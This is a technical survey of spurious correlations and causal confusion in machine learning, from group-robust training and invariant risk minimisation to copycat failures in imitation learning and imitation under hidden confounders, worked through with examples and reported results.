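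Their model adds up a separate risk curve for each feature and for a few pairs of features, so an expert can delete or redraw the asthma curve. Deleting it would give a patient with asthma the same score as an otherwise identical patient without asthma, which is still too low. Redrawing it lets the expert supply the missing information from medical knowledge. Adding a treatment column would be of limited help, because if nearly all asthma patients went to intensive care, the data would contain few who did not. Researchers usually cannot ethically create such cases by randomising care. The researchers on the original project rejected their most accurate models, neural networks, because nobody could tell what other dangerous patterns the networks had learned.

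### Irrelevant and insufficient features

Asthma does matter to pneumonia risk, but interpreting it correctly requires knowing the treatment. Joshi, Pan and He (2022) make a similar point about words in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* Researchers call both a film director's name and the word "not" spurious features, but for different reasons. Replacing "Spielberg" in a review with another name does not change whether the review is positive. "Not" matters in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Contradictions often contain "not", so a model may predict a contradiction whenever the word appears. But a reader can't tell whether "The differential will ___ grow" contradicts an earlier sentence without knowing whether "not" fills the blank.

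Joshi and colleagues define the difference with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity: among cases that have both the feature and the label, the chance that replacing the feature would change the label.
- The probability of sufficiency: among cases that have neither, the chance that adding the feature would produce the label.

A director's name has low necessity and low sufficiency, so it is a nuisance variable. The word "not" has high necessity but low sufficiency, so a good model must use it together with the surrounding words.

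Removing a necessary feature therefore does harm. Joshi and colleagues used an algorithm that repeatedly removes a feature from a language model's internal representation. Removing "!!", which they had added to some sentences as an irrelevant cue, had little effect on accuracy. Removing the amount of word overlap between the two input sentences, which is often necessary, sharply reduced accuracy on the hardest group. One of their artificial tasks shows why. The label is 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: the first two symbols match, or the symbol 2 appears. If 2 appears in half of all sequences, whether or not the first two symbols match, a learner that cannot detect it does no better than chance, so removing the feature replaces a spurious-correlation error with a missing-information error.

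Balancing the data so that the feature no longer predicts the label is safer, but it doesn't make every case equally easy. Models trained only on balanced sentence pairs with high overlap still did badly on pairs with low overlap. Classifying high-overlap pairs may depend on word meanings, while classifying low-overlap pairs may require knowing facts, such as that northern Canada is cold.

Measuring reliance on a necessary feature is also difficult. On high-overlap sentence pairs where the second sentence did not follow from the first, one language model was right 56.2% of the time in a challenge set and 93.6% of the time in an ordinary dataset. The challenge set also contained unusual grammar, which may partly explain the lower score.

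### Group-robust optimisation and last-layer retraining

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, which rare groups barely affect. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimise the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

minimise over θ: max over g of E[ℓ(θ; x, y) | group g]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, ℓ is the loss on an input x with label y, and g runs over the groups, such as waterbirds on land. The method, group distributionally robust optimisation or group DRO, also gives each group an importance, which changes during training. At each step, the algorithm:

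1. draws an example and computes its loss;
2. raises the importance of that example's group, by more if the loss is high;
3. rescales all the importances so that they sum to one;
4. updates the model in proportion to the group's importance.

Group DRO can fail in a large network, because a network that fits every training example has almost no loss in any group. On CelebA, group DRO initially gave the same 41.1% worst-group accuracy as ordinary training. A strong penalty on large weights, which prevented a perfect fit, raised it to 86.7%. With a strong penalty on Waterbirds, group DRO reached 84.6%, while ordinary training fell to 21.3%. Sagawa and colleagues then added C/√n to each group's loss, where n is the group's size and C is a constant, because small groups are easier to overfit. This term is about eight times larger for the smallest Waterbirds group than for the largest, and adding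 it raised worst-group accuracy to 90.5%.

Kirichenko and colleagues take a cheaper route, based on their finding that networks often learn the right features and then weight them badly. They first train a network normally and discard its last layer, which combines the features into a prediction. They then take a small dataset with equal numbers from every group and fit a new last layer to it, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. For stability, they average the weights from ten random balanced subsets. They compared the methods by worst-group accuracy, using Waterbirds, CelebA and MultiNLI, a language-inference dataset in which negation words correlate with contradiction:

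| Method | Group labels used | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Group DRO | All training and validation examples | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation examples only | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% |

The gains came with a drop in average accuracy on Waterbirds, from 98.1% with ordinary training to 93.5% with group DRO and 94.2% with last-layer retraining.

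Retraining the last layer cannot recover a feature that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a network on images that each had a simple digit above a photograph of a car or truck. The digit predicted the label perfectly throughout training, and they could not reliably recover the car-or-truck distinction from the network. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined the method on medical data and concluded that it can improve performance on the worst group but remains susceptible to spurious correlations.

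Both methods require someone to identify the misleading feature in advance and label examples by it. Even methods that train without these group labels usually need them to choose settings, although Puli and colleagues also test their loss without any. Neither method would have fixed the pneumonia model, because giving more weight to asthma patients who received intensive care cannot show what would have happened to them without it.

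### Invariant risk minimisation

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019) proposes using data from several environments, such as different places or times, so that no one has to name the misleading feature. The idea is that the relation between a cow's shape and its label stays the same everywhere, while the relation between grass and the label varies. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of cows and camels. In one country, grass appears behind 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels, and in another behind 60% and 40%. In a classifier that uses only the background, grass should raise the log-odds of a cow by ln(0.9/0.1) = 2.2 in the first country and ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.4 in the second. No single weight on grass is best in both countries, so a method that requires one must ignore the background.

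Formally, the method learns a representation Φ of the input and a classifier β that uses it. It minimises the average loss across environments, subject to β being the best possible classifier on Φ in every environment. This is hard to solve exactly, so in practice engineers replace the condition with a penalty:

minimise over Φ and β: average over environments e of [Rₑ(Φ, β) + λ‖∇β Rₑ(Φ, β)‖²]

Rₑ is the loss in environment e. The gradient term measures how much a small change to β could still improve the fit there, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Every training example needs an environment label, and the misleading correlation has to differ between environments.

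*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) shows that invariant risk minimization often fails even with unlimited data from each environment. In the paper's linear model, the method finds the right predictor only if there are more environments than dimensions of environment-dependent features. Images can have many such dimensions, while datasets often have only a few environments. With too few environments, a predictor that uses only the misleading features can achieve a lower training loss than the right one.

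The non-linear case is worse. Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that nearly minimises the penalised objective and behaves almost perfectly on the training environments. On sufficiently different environments, it gives almost the same answers as a predictor trained in the ordinary way, and its accuracy is close to zero if the misleading correlations reverse. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) raises a further problem, that a predictor invariant across whole populations may not look invariant in finite samples from them.

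### Vision-language models

Models trained on far larger and more varied data still take shortcuts. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 models that answer questions about images, using 1,364 multiple-choice questions built around 124 spurious correlations. The best model answered only 37.1% correctly. This low score exaggerates how often such models fail, because the benchmark began with questions that GPT-4o, a leading model, had already got wrong. Fine-tuning on synthetic examples of spurious correlations raised accuracy to 78.4%, including on types of correlation absent from the fine-tuning data, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to avoid particular shortcuts.

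*Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that large vision-language models still use backgrounds as shortcuts for identifying objects. Its method separates examples by whether the evidence comes from the object or the background, then trains models to unlearn the background associations while still recognising objects. The tests include the Waterbirds dataset and models such as Qwen3.5-9B, which is much smaller than the leading commercial systems.

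## Why do imitators copy signals that do not drive the expert?

Unlike a classifier, a driving policy affects what its camera records next. Nuisance variables that reveal what the expert has just done are therefore especially harmful in imitation learning.

Suppose a driver switches between braking and not braking once every five seconds, while a camera records 12 frames per second. In 59 of every 60 frames, the driver is doing the same thing as in the frame before. A policy that repeats the previous action will match the driver in 98% of frames, including those in held-out recordings. But it cannot drive, because once it controls the car, it repeats its own previous action, so if it starts out not braking, it never brakes. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem.

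In the brake-light example, the dashboard shows the driver's last action, and a policy drives better with the dashboard masked. De Haan and colleagues regard worse performance with more information as the telltale symptom of causal confusion, in which a policy mistakes a correlate of the expert's action for its cause.

Their causal graph explains where the correlation comes from. Some variables in the current state, such as the pedestrian, have an arrow to the expert's action, and the others are nuisance variables. The previous state and action, together called Z, have arrows to every variable in the current state, so the light correlates with braking even though no arrow runs from one to the other. When the policy takes over, its own actions enter Z and the correlation changes, but the pedestrian is still a reason to brake.

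### Adding the previous action to the input

De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar, where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations. One network also received the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in its input or as a digit drawn on the game screen. The other received random noise in place of the number, or a screen without the digit.

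All the policies had almost no error on held-out demonstrations. With enough demonstrations, the policies that were not given the previous action as input approached the expert's performance. The policies that were given it needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or failed completely. In Pong, the network given the digit had a lower held-out loss but also a lower game score.

An earlier driving experiment showed the same pattern, though no one had planted a misleading input. In *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving*, Wang, Devin and colleagues (2019) trained policies to imitate the navigation system of the video game Grand Theft Auto V, using 2.5 million frames from the game. Each policy received the view from the car and an overhead picture of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the picture also showed the car's own recent path.

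| Overhead picture | Recent path shown | Perplexity | Distance between interventions | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facing the direction of travel | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 3.38 |
| Facing the direction of travel | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 6.49 |
| Facing north | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 2.46 |
| Facing north | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 6.60 |

De Haan and colleagues reproduce the first two rows. "Perplexity" is the average negative log-likelihood of the expert's actions in held-out data, so lower is better. A value of 0.834 means the policy typically gave the expert's action a probability of 43%, compared with 37% at 0.989. Showing the path improved this measure, but in the simulator it roughly halved the distance the car could drive before the game had to intervene. Collision counts varied widely between runs, but the same reversal appears in both views.

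This happened even though Wang and colleagues had included some recoveries from mistakes in the training data by briefly disturbing the expert's steering every 30 seconds. They blamed overfitting to the situations the expert encountered, and de Haan and colleagues see strong evidence of causal confusion, but the figures fit both explanations.

### Searching over causal graphs

Masking the dashboard works only if someone already knows that the light is a nuisance variable. De Haan and colleagues first checked whether a standard statistical test could identify nuisance variables from recordings. The test measures whether a variable still helps predict the expert's action once Z, the previous state and action, is known. In MountainCar, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given Z, all three fell below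 0.03 bits, so the test would identify none of them as a cause. It fails because the previous state and action fully determine the car's current state, so the current state adds no information.

Their remedy therefore uses experiments. If the input has n variables and each may or may not be a cause, there are 2ⁿ candidate graphs. The method works as follows:

1. Train one network to act under every graph. For each training example, draw a random string of n ones and zeros, set the variables marked 0 to zero, and give the network both the remaining variables and the string.
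2. Choose a graph and score it. In one version, the policy for that graph controls the system for an episode, and the score is its total reward. In the other, the expert labels states on which the policies for different graphs disagree most, and the score reflects how well the chosen policy matches those labels.
3. Fit a linear regression that predicts the score from the string, with one weight for each variable.
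4. Draw new graphs, favouring those with high predicted scores, and repeat. At the end, keep the most probable graph.

The regression makes the search manageable. For Pong, de Haan and colleagues compressed each image into 30 numbers. That allows more than a billion graphs, but the regression needs only 30 weights and a constant.

In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the true causes and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of episodes. Querying the expert recovered part of it, with far fewer queries than DAgger, the standard method for querying an expert. DAgger needed hundreds of queries in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to do well. On the Atari games, expert queries did not work, but trial runs improved all three policies.

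Trial runs need a reward signal, and people often turn to imitation because they don't have one. The search also assumes that each input is either a cause or a nuisance variable, and it did worse when de Haan and colleagues mixed MountainCar's three inputs together. The reward fell from −137 to −145 after trial runs and from −140 to −165 after expert queries. The search cannot fix an error caused by missing information, because every candidate graph is a selection from the recorded variables.

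### Is this confounding?

In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer and colleagues accept that these failures happen but reject the causal diagnosis. They argue that the state and the expert's action are unconfounded in the experiments of de Haan and colleagues because every relevant variable is observed. Unconfounded, in Pearl's sense, means that the expert acts the same way in a given state whether that state arose naturally or an experimenter set it up.

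The two groups are partly talking about different pairs of variables. Z influences both the brake light and, through the pedestrian, the driver's braking, so it confounds those two when they are considered alone. But the policy receives the pedestrian as well as the light, and once the whole input is fixed, Z has no further influence on what the driver does. With unlimited data covering every combination of inputs, ordinary cloning would learn to brake for pedestrians.

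Spencer and colleagues attribute this copying to feedback combined with either finite data or a model too restricted to represent the expert's rule. An imperfect policy must make some errors. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in only one frame in 60, but those are the frames in which the driver changes action. Feedback then prolongs the error, because a policy that brakes by mistake receives "braking" as its next input and keeps braking.

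They also ran cloning on standard tasks with 25 expert demonstrations, with and without the previous action as an input. Adding it did not hurt performance in MountainCar, where the average reward was −105.4 with it and −107.8 without. The reward fell from 5,349 to 4,451 for a simulated two-legged walker and from 3,353 to 2,919 for a four-legged one, though results varied a lot between runs. The MountainCar failure was therefore avoidable, but the experiment does not show that the extra input is harmless in general. The comparison also leaves out Hopper and the Atari games.

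The same definition explains why Spencer and colleagues make an exception for a truly hidden confounder, such as a horn that the camera does not record. In the recordings, earlier braking is evidence that a horn sounded, so even a policy that fits them perfectly will brake partly because it was already braking. But when the policy itself did the earlier braking, that braking is not evidence of a horn. With a hidden confounder, the expert therefore behaves differently after their own braking than after braking that someone else imposed, and the recordings show only the first case.

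### How errors grow with the length of the task

Suppose a task has T steps, each bad step adds at most 1 to the loss, and a cloned policy errs in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. One early error can spoil every later step. There are T chances to make such an error, and each error can add up to T, so the total extra loss can reach T²ε. With 1,000 steps and an error rate of one in a thousand, the bound is 1,000, so the cloned policy may get every step wrong.

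*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) introduced DAgger (dataset aggregation) to prevent this. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the loop, the current policy acts, the expert says what it should have done in each state it reached, and the policy retrains on all the data so far. If the policy's error rate is ε in the states it visits itself, its total loss exceeds the expert's by at most uTε, where u is the most loss a single wrong action can add if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. With u = 1, the bound in the example falls from 1,000 to 1.

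Spencer and colleagues use these bounds to distinguish three regimes:

| Regime | Can the model represent the expert's rule? | Does the expert visit every state the policy will reach? | Extra cost of cloning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Yes | Not required | Zero with unlimited data | More demonstrations |
| Goldilocks | No | Yes, if only rarely | At most CuTε or T²ε, whichever is smaller | A simulator and the existing demonstrations |
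| Hard | No | No | Up to T²ε | Repeated expert queries |

C is the largest factor by which the policy visits any state more often than the expert does. If C is 10 and u is 1, the bound in the example is 10. In this middle regime, Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which states it visits, then giving more weight to the demonstrations from those states. If the weights are accurate, the bound falls to uTε without any new expert queries. In the hard regime there is nothing to reweight, because the demonstrations contain no examples of the states that need more weight.

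Cloning in the easy regime may work better than these bounds suggest. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) consider an expert who always acts the same way in the same state and a model class that can represent the expert's rule with one policy for all steps. They prove that, for a given number of demonstrations, the cloned policy's shortfall relative to the expert then grows only in proportion to T, provided that training uses the logarithmic loss. Their analysis treats a whole demonstration as one example. A policy that has matched many complete demonstrations will probably match the next one from start to finish, so there will be no first error to compound. They also prove that querying the expert cannot improve on this result without further assumptions. If the expert acts partly at random, the shortfall can again grow quadratically.

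### More demonstrations or different ones

Spencer and colleagues are right that the benchmark failures involve no hidden confounder. The variables that determine the expert's actions are in the data, so these failures are spurious-correlation errors. But the term "finite data" makes the problem sound easier to fix than it is. A policy that has just braked for no reason needs to learn to release the brake, and a competent driver rarely demonstrates that.

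The two groups are close on this practical point. De Haan and colleagues use trial runs and expert queries, which, like DAgger, gather evidence from states the policy reaches on its own. In the horn example, such evidence would correct only the false cue, by teaching a policy not to rely on its own previous braking.

### Robots that need a memory

Many robotics engineers avoid the copycat problem by giving a policy only the latest image or two, but this doesn't work for some tasks. For example, a robot that has to put exactly two scoops of marshmallows into a bowl cannot tell from the current image how many it has already added, so removing the history causes a missing-information error.

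*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* proposes a compromise that keeps the history but trains the network to remove information about the previous action from its internal representation. This worked well on six simulated control tasks but brought no significant improvement with image inputs. In *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025) found the opposite problem in some newer policies. They measured how well a simple network could predict each action from the one before. Policies trained by ordinary regression were more predictable than the expert, as expected if they copy past actions. Diffusion policies, which produce actions by gradually removing noise from a random sequence, were much less predictable than the expert. Training them to reconstruct their past actions as well as predict future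 ones tripled the average success rate of policies with long histories.

Past observations can still harm diffusion policies. In *BPP*, Sobol Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained a two-armed robot on four tasks that require memory. They compared policies that received only the current image, a regular sample of past images, or a few key frames that a vision-language model chose, such as the moment when marshmallows fell into a bowl.

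| Task | Current image | Sampled history | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching drawers for a key | 11.1% | 0.0% | 33.3% |
| Scooping marshmallows twice | 40.0% | 25.0% | 65.0% |
| Replacing a mug | 0.0% | 5.0% | 60.0% |
| Sorting and restacking a puzzle | 6.5% | 21.0% | 56.0% |

In the marshmallow task, the policy with sampled history sometimes made the dropping motion with an empty gripper, as if replaying a demonstration. Sobol Mark and colleagues attribute such failures to demonstrations covering too few of the possible histories, whose number grows exponentially with their length. In a simulated task where a robot had to enter a seven-digit password, they trained its image network to track how many buttons it had pressed. The network tracked the count better on new expert demonstrations, but on the robot's own attempts its accuracy fell from 86% to 18%, and the success rate fell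 from 56% to 19%. Training on exactly the right quantity still made the policy worse, because the cues that revealed it in expert demonstrations did not carry over to the robot's mistakes.

More data can close the gap, at least on some tasks. In the mug task, extra demonstrations at first made the policy with sampled history worse, but with enough of them it caught up with the key-frame policy. Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, trained almost 200 policies and found that longer histories hurt less as datasets grew. The network's design also mattered, and a suitable one reached a high success rate on a version of the marshmallow task with 100 demonstrations and a history of 92 steps. These results support Spencer and colleagues' emphasis on data and model choice, although Agarwal and colleagues note that nobody has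 rigorously tested how far causal confusion affects diffusion policies. *Workspace Models* (2026) still treats shortcuts in long histories as an obstacle when robot data is scarce.

Shortcuts can also come from a single image. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) describes a robot trained to pass a cube from one arm to the other. Its performance dropped sharply after a mild change to its surroundings. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to steer the policy towards the relevant parts of an image. Demonstrations alone do not contain this information about which inputs matter.

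### A shortcut in the training label

In *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026) describe a shortcut that they say no amount of data removes. They leave a large pretrained robot policy unchanged and add a small network that corrects its actions. When the robot makes a mistake, a human operator takes over, and the small network learns from the difference between the operator's action and the one the large policy proposed.

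If the small network sees the proposed action, it can learn to cancel it out. Suppose the operator moves the gripper to position 10. If the large policy proposed 7, the correct label is 3, and if it proposed 4, the label is 6. The small network can fit both by learning "10 minus the proposal". Adding that correction to the proposal leaves only the 10, which the small network has to predict from the camera images by itself. Guo and colleagues prove that, for any training set, learning the best correction from these inputs is equivalent to cloning the operator from scratch.

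The fix is to hide the large policy's proposed action from the small network that corrects it, and reveal only the size of the intended movement. In a simulated task of placing a soft pad on a target, the large policy succeeded 57.5% of the time alone, 95.0% when the small network could not see the proposal, and 40.0% when it could. Corrections made with the proposal visible still raised the average overlap between pad and target from 39.3% to 50.9%, but hiding the proposal raised it to 80.4%. On a real robot plugging connectors into sockets, two hours of human corrections raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3%, while a variant of DAgger reached 20.0% with the same amount of human work.

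Guo and colleagues call this causal confusion and criticise Spencer and colleagues for denying the problem, but their own theorem fits the rival diagnosis rather well. More data would not stop the small network from cancelling the proposal. With enough data and capacity, though, the network would imitate the operator well, and the cancellation would do little harm in situations the operator's corrections covered. It does harm here because a small network trained on a few corrections has to replace a much larger policy in the situations that were too hard for the larger one.

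## What happens when the expert knows something the imitator does not?

In the copycat failures, the recordings contained whatever the expert was responding to. When a driver brakes at a horn that the camera cannot record, that information is missing. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the usual guarantees for imitation methods no longer apply in this situation. An imitator can sometimes still match the expert, but in other cases no number of demonstrations is enough.

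### When imitation is still possible

Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a test that separates these cases. They illustrate it with drones that film highway traffic. A drone records the cars' speeds and positions, Z, and a driver's acceleration, X. The driver also responds to the tail light of the car in front, L, which the drone cannot see from above. The unrecorded reward, Y, depends on X, Z and L.

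In the numerical example, every variable is 0 or 1. The right action is X = 1 when Z and L match and X = 0 when they differ, so a driver who sees both always earns a reward of 1. L is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever Z is, so in the drone data the driver chooses each action half the time for either value of Z. A policy that copies these frequencies perfectly earns 0.5 on average, and so does every other policy that uses only Z.

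Zhang and colleagues call the expert's performance imitable if the recorded data determine a policy that earns the same distribution of rewards as the expert in every model that fits the causal graph. Their test has two steps:

1. Delete the arrows that leave the action X.
2. Look for a set of variables, all available to the imitator, that makes X and Y independent in the remaining graph.

Imitation is possible if and only if such a set exists. The imitator should then copy how the expert's action depends on that set. In the highway graph, Z fails the test because the tail light L confounds the action X and the reward Y, connecting them even after the first step and even when Z is known. If there were no arrow from L to Y, the light would influence the driver without affecting how good the action was, and Z would pass. The imitator still could not predict each action, but its wrong guesses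 would not lower its average reward.

Giving the imitator another recorded variable can make the imitation worse. In a second version of the example, the light does not affect the reward directly, and the data also show whether a car on the left brakes. That car may brake because of the light or because of bad weather, which also affects the reward but is missing from the data. Among cases where the left car brakes, bad weather is more likely when the driver is not reacting to a light. Using the left car's braking therefore links the driver's action to the weather, and so to the reward. In a simulation, the policy that used only Z almost exactly reproduced the expert's distribution of rewards, with a distance of 0.0018, compared with 0.2937 for the policy that used both variables.

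If a graph fails the test, no policy works in every model with that graph, but the actual data may still make imitation possible. Sometimes the action affects the reward only through an outcome that is included in the recordings. If the data also determine how each policy would change that outcome, the imitator can look for a policy that reproduces the outcomes the expert achieved. In an experiment with images of digits, the distance from the expert's rewards was 0.0634 with this method and 0.1900 with cloning.

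### Several actions in a row

*Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) extends the test to sequences of actions. Its first example also involves a horn. The cars in front, behind and to the side together determine whether the horn sounds, so an imitator with cameras on every side can infer this without a microphone and perform as well as the driver. Without the side camera, its average reward falls from 1 to 0.5 whatever policy it uses.

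Another example shows that a test designed for estimating the effects of actions can be misleading when applied to imitation. Two coin flips, U₁ and U₂, each recorded as 0 or 1, are hidden from the imitator. The expert's first action copies U₁. A recorded signal then shows whether the coins differ, and the expert's second action copies that signal. The reward is 1 if the sum of the two actions and U₂ is even, and 0 otherwise. The expert always earns 1 because U₁ and U₂ each enter the sum twice and cancel. This problem passes an older backdoor test for sequences, and the imitator can copy the second action perfectly. But it has to guess the first action, and the signal alone does not reveal how to make up for a wrong guess, so its reward averages 0.5.

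Kumor and colleagues therefore work backwards. They test the last action, replace the expert's rule for it with the imitator's, and then test the action before it in the altered graph. An action also passes if it no longer affects the reward after this replacement. A later action can thus make an early mistake harmless, even if the imitator could not have avoided that mistake.

### Working out the hidden variable from history

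The examples so far give the imitator little chance to learn from experience. But some hidden variables stay fixed for a whole task, so evidence about them accumulates in the history. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a gambling machine with five arms, one of which is correct throughout each episode. The expert knows the correct arm and usually pulls it. The imitator does not know it, but each pull produces a plus or a minus that usually indicates whether the arm was correct, so it could find the correct arm by trying them all.

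Its success depends on how it interprets its own past pulls. Let c be the correct arm, aᵢ the arm on turn i, and oᵢ the feedback. A learner trained only on recordings of the expert, which is an off-policy method, forms this belief:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ [π_E(aᵢ | c) × P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)]

An on-policy learner, which trains on its own interaction with the machine, forms this one:

p(c | history) ∝ p(c) × ∏ᵢ P(oᵢ | aᵢ, c)

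The extra factor in the first formula, π_E(aᵢ | c), is the probability that the expert would pull arm aᵢ if c were correct. It belongs there only when the expert made the pulls, because the imitator's own actions are not evidence of what the expert knew, as in the horn example.

Suppose there are five arms, the expert pulls the correct one 90% of the time and each other arm 2.5% of the time, and the feedback is wrong 20% of the time. The imitator pulls arm 3 at random and gets a minus. This should divide the odds of arm 3 against any other arm by 4, lowering the probability that arm 3 is correct from 20% to about 6%. But the off-policy belief also multiplies those odds by 0.9/0.025 = 36, as if the expert had chosen arm 3. The probability rises to 69% instead, so the imitator will probably pull arm 3 again, and each repetition counts as further evidence that it is correct. Swamy and colleagues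 call this latching.

Both learners ran for 2,000 steps. In a setting where the off-policy learner latched, it repeated its first random choice and had a success rate of 1 in 5, no better than chance. The on-policy learner matched the expert in every setting where the feedback carried any information. The off-policy learner sometimes matched it too, but a slight change in the error rates could make it fail. The example above suggests why, since a minus would divide the odds by 99 if the feedback were wrong only 1% of the time, and that outweighs the factor of 36. Less reliable experts also made latching less common, because their choices are weaker evidence.

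The same problem appeared in simulated robots. Swamy and colleagues rewarded a robot for running at a target speed that the expert knew. In one task, the imitator was told only whether it was running too fast or too slowly, and in another it found out the target speed only after 200 steps. Giving a cloned policy the last five steps of history made it perform worse on average. The on-policy method DAgger showed no sharp decline, and with history it eventually predicted the expert's actions better than it did without history.

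These results are consistent with the impossibility results because on-policy learning succeeds here when the hidden variable stays fixed and the environment keeps revealing it. Swamy and colleagues prove that under these conditions the average gap between the imitator and the expert can shrink to zero, since early mistakes matter less as the task goes on. More history doesn't help if a new hidden value appears at every step and leaves a trace for only one step.

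### Noise that the expert cannot see either

In *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska consider two kinds of hidden variables at once, using airline ticket pricing as an example. Seasonal demand and special events are expert-observable confounders, because the pricing expert knows about them but the dataset omits them. Fluctuating operating costs also alter the final prices, but they are expert-unobservable confounders, because neither the expert, when setting the profit margin, nor the imitator knows them. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis that uses the same framework, calls the first kind privileged information and the second confounding noise. The imitator should try to infer the season, but it should not copy price changes caused by the noise.

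Let sₜ be the recorded state at step t, uₜ the season and eₜ the cost noise, which averages zero. The recorded action is

aₜ = π_E(sₜ, uₜ) + eₜ

The imitator cannot see uₜ, so the best it can do is to average the expert's intended action over the seasons that are plausible given the history hₜ:

π_h(hₜ) = E[π_E(sₜ, uₜ) | hₜ]

Cloning learns something different:

E[aₜ | hₜ] = π_h(hₜ) + E[eₜ | hₜ]

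The last term is generally not zero, because costs persist and have already affected the recent history.

Economists handle such problems with an instrumental variable, which affects the input, is independent of the hidden noise, and affects the outcome only through the input. Suppose the state is s = z + e and the recorded action is a = 2s + e, where z and e are independent with variance 1. Ordinary regression of a on s gives a slope of 2.5, because e raises both. The variable z is a valid instrument. Raising z by 1 raises s by 1 and a by 2 on average, and dividing the second effect by the first gives the true slope of 2.

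Shao and colleagues use older history as the instrument. They assume that the noise at step t is independent of the noise k steps earlier, as when gusts of wind die down. The history up to step t − k then carries no information about eₜ. Averaging both sides of the cloning equation over everything that could follow that older history gives

E[aₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] + E[eₜ | hₜ₋ₖ] = E[π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ]

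and therefore

E[aₜ − π_h(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0

This moment condition contains only recorded variables and the policy, so a fixed set of demonstrations is enough to fit the policy. The algorithm, DML-IL, first learns to generate the next k steps from older history. It then trains the policy on these generated continuations, because in the recorded ones the same noise affects both the history and the action.

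The expected reward that the resulting policy loses relative to the expert over T steps is at most

T² × (cεν + 2δ)

In the first term, ε is the error remaining in the moment condition, ν grows as the instrument weakens, and c depends on the noise distribution. In the second term, δ measures how much information about the variables only the expert sees is missing from the history. Better estimation can reduce ε, but more demonstrations of the same kind leave δ unchanged, so δ represents the missing-information error. The bound is loose. With 100 steps and δ = 0.01, the second term alone is 200, twice the total reward available if each step is worth at most 1. The factor T² also reflects that the policy learns from recordings. Once the imitator sets prices itself, its own earlier prices can mislead it about the season, so the instrument does not rule out latching.

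The experiments used 40 demonstrations of 500 steps each. In the ticket task, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Uses history to infer the season | Corrects for cost noise | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | No | No | Close to a random policy |
| Cloning with history | Yes | No | Close to a random policy |
| ResiduIL | No | Yes | Some reward, but well below DML-IL |
| DML-IL | Yes | Yes | Closest to the expert |

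Methods that addressed only one kind of hidden variable therefore fell short when both were present. Using history gave no benefit unless the method also corrected for the noise. DML-IL's advantage nearly disappeared when the noise lasted 20 steps, because the season changed about every 30 steps and older history then contained little information about the current season. The methods ranked the same on three simulated robots from the MuJoCo physics simulator. The robots' target speed varied during each episode and only the expert knew it, while noise resembling wind disturbed both states and actions.

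Shao and colleagues built these tasks to contain both kinds of hidden variable, so the results support the method where its assumptions hold. They acknowledge that the additive-noise assumption often fails in healthcare. Users also need to know how long the noise lasts, or at least an upper limit on its duration, and they generally cannot verify this from data.

### Is causal confusion just a hidden confounder?

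Shao and colleagues also argue that causal confusion is a special case of their framework. In the brake-light example, they treat the hazard that makes the driver brake as a hidden confounder that affects both the braking and the light. This would make a spurious-correlation error a kind of missing-information error.

The rewriting is formally possible, since one can represent almost any correlation as the effect of a common cause. But it puts the hazard in the wrong category. Shao and colleagues label the hazard expert-unobservable noise, which by their definition the expert does not take into account, yet the driver brakes because of it. A method that averaged the hazard away as noise would remove the reason for braking.

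The rewriting doesn't change what the data contain, so the remedy still depends on whether the camera captured the pedestrian. Shao and colleagues accept much of this and stress that the earlier work on causal confusion addresses a different practical problem, in which the supposed hidden confounders are present in the observations.

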